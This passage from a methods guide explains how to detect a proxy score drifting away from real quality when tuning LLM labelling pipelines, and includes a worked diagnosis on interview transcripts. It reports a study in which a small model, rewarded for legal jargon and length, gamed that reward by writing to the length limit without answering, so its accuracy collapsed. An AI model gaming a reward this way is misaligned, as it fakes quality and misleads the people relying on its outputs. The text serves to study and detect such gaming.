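The gain in accuracy depends on both the win rate and how often the two versions' labels differ. If the labels differ on 15% of transcripts, and the new version is right on 60% of those and the old version on the other 40%, accuracy rises by 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 3 percentage points. The comparison can't show whether both versions are poor, so the experts should separately check a random sample of the outputs on which the versions agree.

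### Tracking the gap during a long search

During a long search, a team can repeat the quality check at intervals to detect when the score diverges from quality. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried two statistics for detecting this divergence. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. They separately recorded whether its answers were correct.

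The first statistic is a rolling correlation between the proxy score P and the quality score Q over the most recent outputs:

rolling correlation = corr(P, Q) over the last W outputs

The second is the regret gap, the gain in the proxy that a gain in quality doesn't explain:

regret gap = [P(now) − P(start)] − α × [Q(now) − Q(start)]

Here P and Q are smoothed averages, and α converts quality into the proxy's units. Sahoo and Shenk estimated α as Cov(P, Q) / Var(Q) during the first 10% of training. If both measures are percentages of the same transcripts, α can be 1. On the transcript team's held-out set, agreement rose by 6 points and the expert pass rate by 3, so the regret gap is 3 points, the same as the proxy gap.

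In the legal experiment, the proxy rose steadily while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The final correlation was −0.020 and the regret gap was 1.097. Most of the drop in accuracy came from missing answers. The share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9% because the model wrote until it reached the length limit. The model may have learned to avoid answering, or the limit may have cut the answer off.

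The correlation doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount, so it wouldn't detect a stock phrase that added one point to every mark. The regret gap would, but it depends on α. Sahoo and Shenk's method assumes that score and quality rise together early in training. In their run, however, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% between steps 15 and 45 of 476 while the proxy rose. If α came out negative, a fall in quality would reduce the regret gap.

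Both statistics also require a trusted measure of quality, and the results depend on how that measure scores missing answers. Sahoo and Shenk gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one. By this measure, quality on the test questions fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because the missing answers replaced wrong ones as well as right ones. A team that needs an answer for every case should count a missing answer as a failure.

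The experiment used one model and one training run, but it also shows why a diagnostic shouldn't share features with the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk designed another score to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly. That score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so nearly every answer reached the maximum after training and the score could no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

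### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the transcript team tunes its pipeline, and agreement with the coders on the tuning set rises from 74% to 84%. The team then has to decide whether to keep the new version, repair it or revert to the old one.

1. Mechanical checks. Every output is readable, and the new version matches none of the ten reversed labels. A parser fault or a leaked label file is therefore unlikely.

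2. Fresh cases. Only 6 of the 10 points survive on the held-out set, but that is more than twice their standard error, so the team continues.

3. Newer cases. The team conducted the interviews after the model's cutoff and hasn't published them, so the model can't have seen them in training.

4. Changed inputs. The team takes 60 transcripts of people who left for reasons other than health, all of which both versions label correctly, and adds a routine visit to the doctor. The old version changes 4 labels to "health", and the new version changes 21. In the new prompt, the team finds a rule that seeing a doctor shortly before leaving suggests a health reason.

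5. Blind comparison. Expert review of the held-out set put the gain in quality at 3 points, but with a standard error of over 2 points. The team therefore runs both versions on the 9,400 transcripts without reference labels. The labels differ on 1,410 of them, and experts compare a random 200. They can't decide on 6, and prefer the new version on 116 of the other 194, or 60%. If the versions were equally good, so uneven a result would occur less than 1% of the time. Across all the transcripts, the new version is about 3 points more accurate.

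The new version is better overall, and reverting would give up that improvement. But in 50 of the 78 pairs it lost, the speaker had mentioned a doctor but left for a reason other than health. Most of these speakers were nurses, so keeping the version unchanged would exaggerate the share of nurses who left because of their health.

The team repairs the pipeline by deleting the rule about doctors and having coders relabel the affected transcripts without seeing any model's output. It then repeats the checks on transcripts it hasn't used before. Adding a visit to the doctor now changes only 5 of 60 labels, and experts prefer the repaired version to the unrepaired one in 136 of 194 new decided pairs. Agreement with the coders' original held-out labels has fallen from 80% to 78%, because the repaired pipeline no longer reproduces the coders' mistake.

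The team keeps the repaired version despite its lower score. It would have reverted to the old version if the experts had preferred it, or if the team had found serious errors among the nurses and couldn't fix the cause. Before reporting how many nurses left because of their health, the team still has to correct the estimate using a random audited sample.
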